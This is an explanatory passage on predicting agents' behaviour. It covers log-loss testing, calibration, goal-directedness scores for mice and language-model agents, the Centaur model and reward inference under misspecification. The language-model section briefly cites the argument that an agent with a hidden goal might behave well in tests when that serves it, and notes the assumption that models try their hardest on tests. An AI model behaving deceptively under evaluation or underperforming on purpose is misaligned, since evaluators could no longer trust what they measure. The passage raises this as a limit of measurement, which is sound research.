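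Having too many explanations is also a danger. Habit, a short search and a false belief all predict that the commuter will take A on day five, and someone determined to find a bias could add several more. A forecaster can weigh these hypotheses by Bayes' rule, as with unknown goals, but needs observations for which they make different predictions. For example, telling the commuter only that B is open would correct the false belief, but would not help a commuter who had never looked far enough ahead to find the shortcut.

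## Testing the predictions

A fair test of a model uses behaviour that played no part in fitting it. Several models can explain why the commuter took route A on four mornings, but the forecaster already knew about those mornings when building the models. To test them, the forecaster sets aside part of the record, fits each model to the rest, and computes its average log loss on the held-out part. The forecaster must also choose the features, the penalties and β without looking at the held-out part, or the results will look better than they should.

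Which data to hold out depends on what the forecast is for. Someone predicting what this commuter will do next month should hold out the latest mornings, while someone predicting strangers should hold out all the data from some people.

Suppose the forecaster fits several models to the first four mornings and leaves them unchanged for the next twenty. On those twenty mornings the commuter takes A 14 times, B 5 times and C once.

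| Model | A | B | C | Average log loss | Favourite correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.10 | – |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 27% | 72% | 1% | 1.23 | 25% |
| Softmax, fitted β = 0.27 | 36% | 48% | 16% | 0.99 | 25% |
| Counting past walks | 71% | 14% | 14% | 0.82 | 70% |
| Policy distribution, β = 1 | 73% | 17% | 10% | 0.78 | 70% |
| Near-certainty about A | 99% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.60 | 70% |

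A useful model should at least predict better than giving every route an equal chance, and softmax with β = 1 does not. Fitting β brings the loss below 1.10, but counting past walks, with one imaginary walk added for each route, does better without using the rewards. The forecaster should always include a model trained on behaviour alone, because without that comparison the fitted softmax model would look like a modest success.

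The policy distribution uses both the rewards and the record, and its loss is 0.04 lower than counting's. Twenty mornings are too few to trust such a small difference. If two of the five B mornings had been C mornings, counting would have had the lower loss.

A baseline that gives every action an equal chance can also be too easy to beat. When one action is very common, as "stay" was in the Overcooked recordings, a better baseline sets each action's probability to its overall frequency.

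Researchers should check beforehand that the test can work. In *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026) simulate choices from each candidate model and check whether their fitting procedure recovers the right parameters and picks the right model. If the procedure cannot distinguish a simulated habit from a simulated short search, it will not distinguish them with the same amount of real data.

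### Accuracy and calibration

The last three models in the table have the same accuracy because each gives A the highest probability. But the model that gives A 99% has a higher log loss than one that gives every option an equal chance, because it gave the other options almost no probability on the six mornings when it was wrong. Accuracy depends only on which option a model ranks first, so it doesn't measure overconfidence.

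A forecaster can look for overconfidence by checking *calibration*. This means collecting all the forecasts of about 70%, for any option, and checking how often the event happened. If the model is well calibrated, it happened about 70% of the time, and the same holds for forecasts of 10%, 20% and so on. In the commuter's case, the counting forecast gave A 71%, and A happened 70% of the time. Softmax with β = 1 gave B 72%, but B happened only 25% of the time.

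Measuring calibration takes a lot of data. If 20 events each have a true probability of 70%, anywhere from 10 to 18 of them could easily happen. With 100 events, the range is about 61 to 79.

A well-calibrated forecast can still be a poor one. Suppose another commuter takes A on every dry morning and B on every wet one, and 70% of mornings are dry. A forecast of 70% for A every day is perfectly calibrated, with a log loss of 0.61. A forecaster who checks the weather and assigns 95% probability to the correct route is underconfident, because the weather fully determines the route, but has a log loss of only 0.05. The choice between models should therefore rest on log loss, while calibration helps to explain what is wrong with the worse model.

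### Measuring goal-directedness

The gap between a reward-based forecast and a forecast of equal chances can also measure how strongly an agent appears to pursue a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases such a measure on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals. Dennett argued that this stance is justified when it helps us predict what the system will do. On this view, we may say that a mouse wants cheese if assuming so improves our forecasts of where it goes.

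Their measure is *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG:

MEG = max over β of E[Σ (ln π_β(a_t | s_t) − ln(1/n))].

Here π_β is the policy that the soft value recursion gives for the proposed goal at rationality β, n is the number of available actions, and the expectation is over the agent's actual behavior. MEG is therefore the log loss of predicting that all n actions are equally likely, minus the log loss of the best-fitting softmax model. Trying every β allows for agents at all levels of competence.

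In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Reaching the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The softmax probability of going towards the cheese is

exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)) = 1/(1 + exp(−2β)).

The best fit gives the mouse a 0.8 probability of reaching the cheese, so exp(2β) = 0.8/0.2 = 4 and β = ln 2 = 0.69. The expected log probability of the mouse's move is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Under equal chances it is ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score, which is the difference between the two, is 0.19. For a mouse that always reaches the cheese, the best β is infinite, the log probability is 0 and the score is 0.69, the highest possible for a choice between two actions.

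MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal over chance. After 20 runs, the first mouse's moves are typically about 47 times as probable under the softmax model as under equal chances.

The forecaster has to refit β whenever the unit of utility changes. Doubling the payoffs to 2 and −2 describes the same preference, but it changes the score if β stays fixed:

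| Mouse | Payoffs | Score with β = 1 | Score with β refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the cheese 80% of the time | 1 and −1 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| The same | 2 and −2 | −0.13 | 0.19 |
| Always reaches the cheese | 1 and −1 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| The same | 2 and −2 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

With β fixed at 1, doubling the payoffs makes the first mouse look worse than chance and the second look more goal-directed. Refitting β for the first mouse halves it and restores the original forecast.

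Refitting also allows β to be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always reaches it, because β = −∞ predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues defend this result, saying that the score measures how unlikely the mouse's performance is to be an accident, and that always missing the cheese is as unlikely as always finding it. They add that anyone who prefers a negative score for avoidance can multiply by −1 when the agent does worse than random. The unsigned score makes sense for forecasting, since avoidance is just as predictable as pursuit, but the sign is essential for deciding whether an agent pursues a dangerous goal.

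Fitting β to the same runs used for scoring makes the score too high in small samples. A mouse that moves at random has a true score of 0, but if it goes towards the cheese in 7 runs out of 10 by chance, its estimated score is 0.08. Fitting β on some runs and scoring the others fixes this.

### When the goal is unknown

If the forecaster doesn't know the goal, MEG is the highest score over a set of candidate goals, so it depends heavily on which candidates are included. A commuter who always takes A scores only 0.09 when the routes have the values 4, 5 and 1, but scores the maximum of 1.10 if the forecaster may give the routes any values. Any fixed habit would also reach the maximum under that rule, so the score of 1.10 is not evidence of a goal.

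MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining goals over outcomes instead of the agent's own actions. They tested the measure in a grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent has to cross from one corner to another without stepping onto a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. They scored optimal policies for goals of one to four squares, once using the true reward and once letting a neural network search for the goal that predicted best:

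| Squares that count as the goal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 37.8 | 21.4 | 16.8 | 18.9 |
| Best goal found | 34.3 | 32.1 | 33.6 | 35.4 |

These scores are much higher than the mouse's because they add up over many moves. The score for the true reward mostly falls as the goal gets larger, because more policies reach a large goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its path better than the true one, and the search could find such a goal. The search can also stop before it finds the best candidate, which is probably why its result scored below the true reward for the smallest goal.

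Another experiment mixed random moves into the agent's policy. With 10% random moves the true reward scored 2.4, and with 50% it scored 0.20. The drop at 10% is surprisingly steep for an agent that is still mostly optimal. This is probably because a random step near a cliff can lose a lot of reward, and a softmax model can fit such mistakes only by lowering β. If so, the score reflects the kind of mistakes an agent makes as well as their number.

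Computing MEG requires running different policies in the environment, so a log of past behaviour is not enough. The computation may also be infeasible in large environments. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they differ on the first move and then visit different places. A low score may also mean only that the forecaster considered the wrong outcomes.

### Language-model agents

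An agent can also score low because it lacks skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore ask how fully a model uses the abilities it has. Their score is

(actual return − random return) / (return from full use of its abilities − random return).

Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random stacking gives 15 cm, and a model with these skills should manage 18 cm. If the model builds a 17 cm tower, its score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 2/3. A model that does worse than random gets a negative score.

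The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025. They estimated each model's abilities by testing each skill separately, such as judging a block's height from noisy measurements, and then simulated how well a model with those skills could do on the whole job. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger job than when it was the entire task, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

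Newer models are far more capable, so the rankings are out of date, but the method still shows that forecasters may overestimate an agent's performance if they predict it from tests of its separate skills. One weakness of the method is that it assumes models try their hardest on the short tests.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to walk to a goal square in grids of different sizes. They estimated its policy by counting its moves over repeated runs. They could not use the probabilities the model assigned to its moves, because these approached 100% once it had finished reasoning.

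The model's moves became less accurate and more varied as the grids got larger and had more walls, so one fixed error rate would not fit all the grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When the model needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. In grids with no door and a useless key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. When there were two equally short paths and one contained a useless key, the model collected the key 67% of the time. A softmax model with a reward only for reaching the goal would give each path a probability of 50% at any value of β.

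Arghal and colleagues also decoded a rough map and planned moves from the model's internal activity, and found that its actions were broadly consistent with them. They argue that behaviour alone is not enough to identify an agent's goal, because an agent with a different goal might behave well in a test when this serves its purposes. They also cite *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), which objects that behavioural measures deal poorly with vague goals, uncertainty and several interacting agents. A good held-out score can therefore support a forecast of what an agent will do without establishing what its goal is.

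### Models trained on behaviour alone

*Imitation learning* fits a policy directly to recorded states and actions, without inferring a reward. The simplest version is counting the commuter's walks. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes the most ambitious version for human choices, Centaur, which is built from Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B.

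Psych-101 contains 160 psychology experiments rewritten as text, including the instructions and every choice each person made. It covers 60,092 people and about 10.7 million choices. A language model was trained on this text to predict only the words that record people's responses. Training left the original model fixed and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.15% of its size.

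Centaur's training data left out 10% of the participants in each experiment. Its average log loss on these people was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for specialised models from psychology. This means Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of 64%, while the specialised models gave it 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

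The researchers also tested experiments that were not in the training data:

| New experiment | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

The specialised model for the three-option task used parameters from a two-option version and was barely better than equal chances at 1.10. This seriously challenges the idea that a model with explicit rewards will automatically predict better when conditions change.

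The main comparison somewhat favours Centaur. As Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, the specialised models used one set of parameters for everyone, whereas psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately.

### What critics found

Part of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in people's earlier choices. Xie and Zhu report in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that Centaur beat specialised models even without a description of the task, but did worse than those models on other tasks without the choice history. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions in four tasks with an order to choose the letter J every time. Centaur should then have predicted J throughout, but it still predicted people's real choices better than the specialised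 models in all four tasks. Given only the list of past choices, it beat them in two. It did significantly better with the original text, however, so it was not ignoring the task altogether.

A forecaster can legitimately use past choices, as the counting model did to learn that the commuter takes A. Problems arise when there are no past choices, or when the model has to continue from its own predictions.

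Suppose a commuter takes route A for 50 mornings, then roadworks begin and the commuter takes route B for the next 50. A model that assigns 95% probability to the previous morning's route will predict the right route on 98 of the 99 mornings after the first, with a log loss of 0.08. But if the model generates 100 mornings from its own earlier outputs, it will switch routes about once every 20 mornings, whether or not there are roadworks.

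Namazova and colleagues found this kind of failure in Centaur. They had it choose between an option that paid off 80% of the time and one that paid off 20% of the time, then swapped the odds after 50 rounds. In some runs Centaur never switched. Llama without the extra training predicted individual choices less well but adapted more naturally when it ran alone. In a second task, people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn, but Centaur did not reproduce this. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as much as people in that task, 54.1 points against 52.8, but it is possible to earn a similar amount with a different pattern of choices.

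Newer results with simulated participants are more encouraging. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used AI agents to develop theories from experiments on Centaur, each with 25 simulated participants, and then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people. It reports that theories from simulated data can generalise to humans. Centaur can therefore be useful for generating hypotheses even if its simulated behaviour is not always realistic.

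Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that it lacks basic human limits, so it behaves implausibly under simple manipulations. O'Grady (2025) reports complaints in *Science* that it recalls more digits than people can and responds with superhuman speed. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that matching people's outputs does not show that the underlying process is human-like. Those who want only forecasts can accept the last two objections and still use Centaur, but they should also worry about implausible behaviour in unusual conditions.

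### When a reward-based model is still preferable

A model trained on behaviour alone is hard to outperform when there are many records from the same people in the same setting. A reward-based model is more attractive when there are few records, and when the forecaster already knows most of what the agent cares about. It also has an advantage in predicting a long journey from the start, because its forecast still heads towards the destination after getting an early turn wrong. It also lets the forecaster see which features the prediction depends on, and change one of them.

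Binz and colleagues used Centaur to improve a simpler model of how people choose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. In the first version of the simpler model, people counted the positive ratings and used the most reliable expert only to break ties. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but this model did not, and found that people sometimes picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it.

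They therefore replaced the strict order with a weighted average of the two rules. Each rule scores the products by a weighted sum of ratings and applies softmax. They compared the models using a measure that penalises poor fit and extra parameters, so lower scores are better. The simple model's score improved from 181.7 to 71.7, while Centaur scored 72.5.

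## Using the model in new situations

A model can pass a held-out test and still fail when conditions change, because the held-out mornings came from the old conditions. Suppose a commuter has taken route A every morning for two weeks, and the forecaster has two explanations. The commuter may enjoy the view along A, which adds 4 to its value, so that the routes are worth 8, 5 and 1. Or the routes may be worth 4, 5 and 1 as before, and the commuter may not know that route B exists. At β = 1, the softmax rule gives these probabilities for A:

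| Explanation | So far | After a sign for B goes up | If C closes instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the view | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Doesn't know about B | 95% | 27% | 100% |

The two explanations disagree completely about the sign, and the worst-case guarantee on log loss may lapse once it goes up.

### Goals and biases fit the record together

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call the rule that turns a reward into behaviour a *planner*. A person's behaviour depends on both the planner and the reward, and an observer sees neither. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward.

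At least three simple pairs of reward and decision rule explain a commuter who always takes route A. The commuter may get a reward of 1 from A and choose the best route, get a reward of −1 from A and choose the worst route, or have no preferences and take A regardless. More observation doesn't remove this ambiguity, since the proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every state.

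The usual way to break such ties is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. We can calculate the person's behaviour from any pair that fits, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. Each of the three pairs above needs only a program for the behaviour and a few extra lines, so it is about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

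A realistic account of a person probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers can affect what they will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the realistic account needs a longer program, and their whole result assumes a reasonable programming language.

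Simplicity also fails to distinguish the true pair from its mirror image, in which both the reward and the planner's response to it are reversed. Poker provides a related example. Alice matches Bob's bet with a hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. This makes sense if she wants money, because Bob probably doesn't have those cards. It also makes sense if she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and takes his confidence as a sign that he has them. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help show which she wants.

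These ambiguities matter less for forecasting than for helping someone. A mirror-image pair predicts the same actions as the original in every situation, so a forecaster can use either, but someone who relied on the mirror image to help the commuter would do the opposite of what the commuter wants. The pair with no preferences is a problem for forecasters too, because it only reproduces the recorded choices and would miss any effect of the sign.

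### Learning the bias from many tasks

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add assumptions about what people want and how they reason. They point out that people often agree about what others want, so people must already share some such assumptions.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to keep these assumptions to a minimum. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and trained a neural network to act as the planner. Assuming consistency is not enough, because the mirror-image pair also satisfies that assumption. They therefore also assumed either that the observer knows the reward in some of the tasks, or that the person is close to optimal, in which case they first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent.

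They tested both versions on 12 kinds of simulated agent in small grid worlds, including short-sighted, overconfident and noisy ones. They measured how much of the possible reward someone would earn by planning with the inferred reward. They also moved the walls and checked how often each method predicted the agent's next action.

| Planner | Reward earned, all agents | Reward earned, optimal agent | Actions predicted after walls moved, optimal agent |
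|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network trained to follow softmax | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learned, some rewards known | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learned, starting from optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learned, no optimal start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact calculation | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming either standard model. Shah and colleagues still concluded that the errors the neural network introduces outweigh this benefit, because an exact planning calculation recovered the reward much better. The exact calculation did do much better for the agents without noise, but it earned only 8.7% when the agent followed the softmax rule, and over all 12 agents it did worse than both of the main learned versions.

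The method in the fifth row, which ran without the optimal start, inferred nearly worthless rewards but predicted actions on the altered maps better than any other method, because its wrong planner made up for the wrong reward. A forecast can therefore transfer to new situations even when the inferred goal is wrong, so a good forecast on a new map is weak evidence that the goal is right.

All of these agents were simulated and had the same bias in every task. Shah and colleagues consider a constant bias a strong assumption, since people may use different shortcuts in different kinds of task.

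### How much mismatch each model tolerates

Most forecasters choose a behavioural model in advance, knowing that it is partly wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which errors are harmless. They call a model robust to a mismatch if fitting it to unlimited data from the real agent still gives a reward equivalent to the true one. Two rewards can count as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order.

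| Assumed model | Mismatches that preserve the optimal policies | Mismatches that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal agent | None | None |
| Softmax | Any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy only |

Suppose routes A, B and C are worth 4, 5 and 1, and the commuter takes A on 10% of mornings, B on 60% and C on 30%. A softmax model fitted to these choices correctly ranks B highest but wrongly ranks C above A. If B closes, the model gives C a probability of 75%, although A is worth much more.

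A softmax model allows for occasional mistakes, but it always gives the best action the highest probability. It therefore mispredicts a commuter who usually takes route A when route B is better.

All three models need the correct discount factor and transition probabilities to predict choices reliably in new situations. Suppose someone can have a reward worth 89 today or one worth 100 tomorrow, and multiplies tomorrow's rewards by 0.9. Waiting is then worth 90, so at β = 1 the person waits 73% of the time. A forecaster who knows that tomorrow's reward is worth 100 but assumes a discount factor of 0.95 calculates that waiting is worth 95. To explain the same choices, the forecaster has to infer that today's reward is worth 94 instead of 89. If the person then chooses between today's reward and a new one worth 92, also available today, they take the new one 95% of the time, but the forecaster's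 model predicts 12%.

A wrong belief about how often a bridge closes can cause the same kind of error. These errors are worst when large rewards almost cancel out, because a small error in the discount factor or the odds then outweighs the difference that determines the choice.

Skalse and Abate (2024) measured these errors with a distance between rewards. This distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies identically, and it never exceeds 1. They proved that even a tiny error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can produce a distance of about 0.5, which they consider very large. A tiny change in the observed behaviour can bring the distance close to 1.

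That last result need not make forecasts much worse. Suppose B is worth 0.01 more than A and these are the only routes. The commuter takes B 50.25% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point can reverse the inferred ranking. Because the distance does not depend on the size of the preference, this reversal counts as a complete failure. But under either reward, the commuter is predicted to take each route about half the time, and the forecasts differ much only if something magnifies the difference in value between the routes.

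### When small mismatches stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also begin with a worst case, in which the model almost matches a person's real behaviour in every state, yet the inferred reward is badly wrong. But to construct this case, they had to make the person unusually likely to take exactly the recorded actions, while similar actions remained unlikely.

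They rule out such cases with a condition called *strong log-concavity*, which requires the log probability of each action to curve downwards, by at least some amount c, as the reward weights change. Roughly, raising the reward for chocolate must never make someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. If the real person and the model both satisfy this condition, and only one reward fits best, then

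expected squared error in the reward weights ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model,

where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the states the person visits.

Suppose B is worth 1 more than A, so softmax at β = 1 predicts that the person will choose B 73% of the time, but they actually choose it 70% of the time. The forecaster then infers a difference of 0.85, an error of 0.15. If the forecaster knows that the difference is at most 1 in either direction, c is 0.20 and the bound on the error is 0.16. If the forecaster has to allow for differences of up to 5, the same mismatch gives a bound of 0.85. The bound is looser because choices become almost certain when the difference is large, so they reveal little about its exact size.

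Hong and colleagues derive similar bounds for people with the wrong discount factor or false beliefs about where actions lead. These bounds can be very loose. With three actions, rewards of up to 5, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, the bound on the divergence is 300, while treating the three actions as equally likely gives a log loss of only 1.10.

Their experiments are more useful than these bounds. In grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, small mismatches between simulated people and the model led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers also recorded ten people playing the game, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. They then trained one policy to imitate all ten players. As they moved the assumed model from near-optimal play towards this policy, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. However, the unknown reward was one number, the position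 of the landing pad, so the test provides little evidence about rewards with many parts.

Skalse and Abate object that several rewards usually fit the data equally well, and that nobody knows how often log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues themselves found a simple navigation problem where it fails. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the distance between reward weights, since a very small reward and its opposite are close together but lead to opposite actions.

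The two sets of results are compatible. Skalse and Abate show what can go wrong when any reward is possible, while Hong and colleagues show that these problems often don't arise in simple tasks. But natural biases can also cause serious errors, as Chan and colleagues found when they used softmax to infer the rewards of biased agents. In one example, a short-sighted agent goes to a nearby reward because it can't see a better one further away. An observer using softmax would infer that the distant reward isn't much better, and would underestimate how strongly the agent would prefer it if both were close.

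### When the list of options is wrong

The commuter who doesn't know about B is choosing from fewer options than the forecaster assumes. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts, because of their flashy packaging, and buys them. An observer who thinks the shopper also considered the cheaper packet will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

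The worst errors occur when the observer lists an option the person doesn't have and leaves out one that the person rejected. Suppose B takes 10 minutes, A takes 11 and C takes 14. The commuter dislikes walking and knows only A and C, so A is the sensible choice. A forecaster starts out undecided between a commuter who loses 1 per minute of walking and one who gains 1 per minute. After walks along A, at β = 1, the probability that the commuter likes walking is:

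| Options on the forecaster's list | After one walk | After four walks |
|---|---|---|
| A and C (correct) | 5% | 0.0006% |
| A, B and C | 15% | 0.1% |
| A and B | 73% | 98% |

With only A and B on the list, the commuter seems to choose the longest walk available, so the forecaster becomes confident of the opposite of the truth. Adding C corrects this, even though B is still wrongly on the list.

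Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated grid worlds, where they measured regret relative to an observer with the correct list. Most errors in the list did no harm, and median regret was zero for every type of error. But when the observer's list contained the best option and the person's didn't, average regret was 0.23 if the observer had only added options and 2.06 if the observer had also left some out.

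They therefore suggest making the list too long rather than too short. This is sensible, but a long list isn't always safe. In another of their tests, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal. The observer's list had one extra path, which avoided a hazard by stopping elsewhere, and the inference was very poor. A forecaster who lengthens the list should also group near-duplicates to avoid the red and blue bus problem.

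### Agents who are optimal in their own model

An agent that always takes the action it expects to be best can still be unpredictable when its situation changes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an AI system of this kind that correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the setting where it trained. The observer knows what the system is trying to achieve, but not how the system thinks those effects come about.

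In one example, the system chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Blood pressure has two levels, and 40% of patients are at the higher one. All of these patients do well under treatment 1, and half of them do well under treatment 0. The system will now treat people who take a second drug that puts them all at the higher level.

The drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients who would have been at the higher level anyway. These patients add 40 percentage points to the overall success rate under treatment 1 and 20 under treatment 0. The training data contain no information about how the other 60% will respond at the higher level, so the system could predict any success rate from 0% to 100% for them. Its predicted success rate for all patients can therefore be anywhere from 40% to 100% under treatment 1 and from 20% to 80% under treatment 0.

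The *preference gap* is the difference between the success rates the system expects from the two treatments. The lowest possible gap in favour of treatment 1 is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the lowest possible gap in favour of treatment 0 is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that fit the training data perfectly and lead to opposite choices.

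A treatment can be ruled out here only if the guaranteed gap in favour of the other one is positive, which requires that more than half of the patients were already at the higher level. Suppose 90% were. Suppose also that 80% of all patients were at the higher level and did well under treatment 1, and that 50% of all patients were at the higher level and did badly under treatment 0. The guaranteed gap in favour of treatment 1 is then 0.8 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.3, so the system will choose treatment 1.

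Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions:

| What the observer assumes | Lowest gap in favour of treatment 1 | Lowest gap in favour of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The system predicts training outcomes exactly | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its predicted probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues a related goal, met in at least 90% of the cases that count as successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
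| New patients are older, and 90% are at the higher level for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Blood pressure changes in some unspecified way | −1 | −1 |

The values in the second row are estimates from random sampling, and the exact worst cases are slightly lower, at −0.6 and −0.9. Weaker assumptions widen the ranges, but the ranges remain informative unless the observer knows nothing about the change. If the agent notices only differences above some threshold, the observer can rule something out only when the guaranteed gap exceeds that threshold. Watching the agent in several settings narrows the range, as does knowing which causes affect both blood pressure and recovery.

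### Deciding whether to give one forecast or a range

The first practical step is to identify what the change affects.

| Change | Example | How far to trust the old model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The commuter sets off from a friend's house | Usually safe if the record covers the roads involved |
| A familiar condition becomes permanent | It now rains every day | Fairly safe if rain was common in the record |
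| Odds or delays | The bridge closes more often | Depends on the assumed beliefs and discount factor |
| Information or options | A sign for B goes up | Least safe, because the record may not show what the agent knew |

Skalse and Abate's 2023 results support the first and third rows. With unlimited data and the correct softmax model, the inferred reward gives the right optimal policies from any starting point. No standard model guarantees this once the transition probabilities or the discount factor change, even if the model was correct before the change. Limiting the possible rewards can restore the guarantee, but only if the true reward is among those that remain.

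The forecaster should then repeat the forecast under every explanation that fits the record reasonably well, and vary β, the discount factor and the list of options within plausible limits. If C closes, the probability that the commuter chooses A is 95% under one explanation and 100% under the other, so a single forecast is enough. If a sign for B goes up, the probabilities are 95% and 27%, and the forecaster should report both and explain why they differ.

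Someone who needs a single number can average over the explanations, as with unknown goals. If the two explanations are equally likely, the average probability of choosing A is 61%. That is a reasonable number to bet on, but it doesn't show that the commuter will probably either keep taking A almost every day or mostly switch to B.

A forecaster may be able to narrow the range with little effort. One way is to hold out one kind of condition, such as all the wet mornings, and test whether a model fitted to the dry ones predicts them. Another is to observe the agent in several environments. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* credits Cao and colleagues with showing that this reduces the ambiguity in the reward. For the commuter, the best test is to mention route B. If the commuter takes it the next morning, the odds that they hadn't known about it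 rise to 15 to 1, and the average forecast for route A falls from 61% to 31%.
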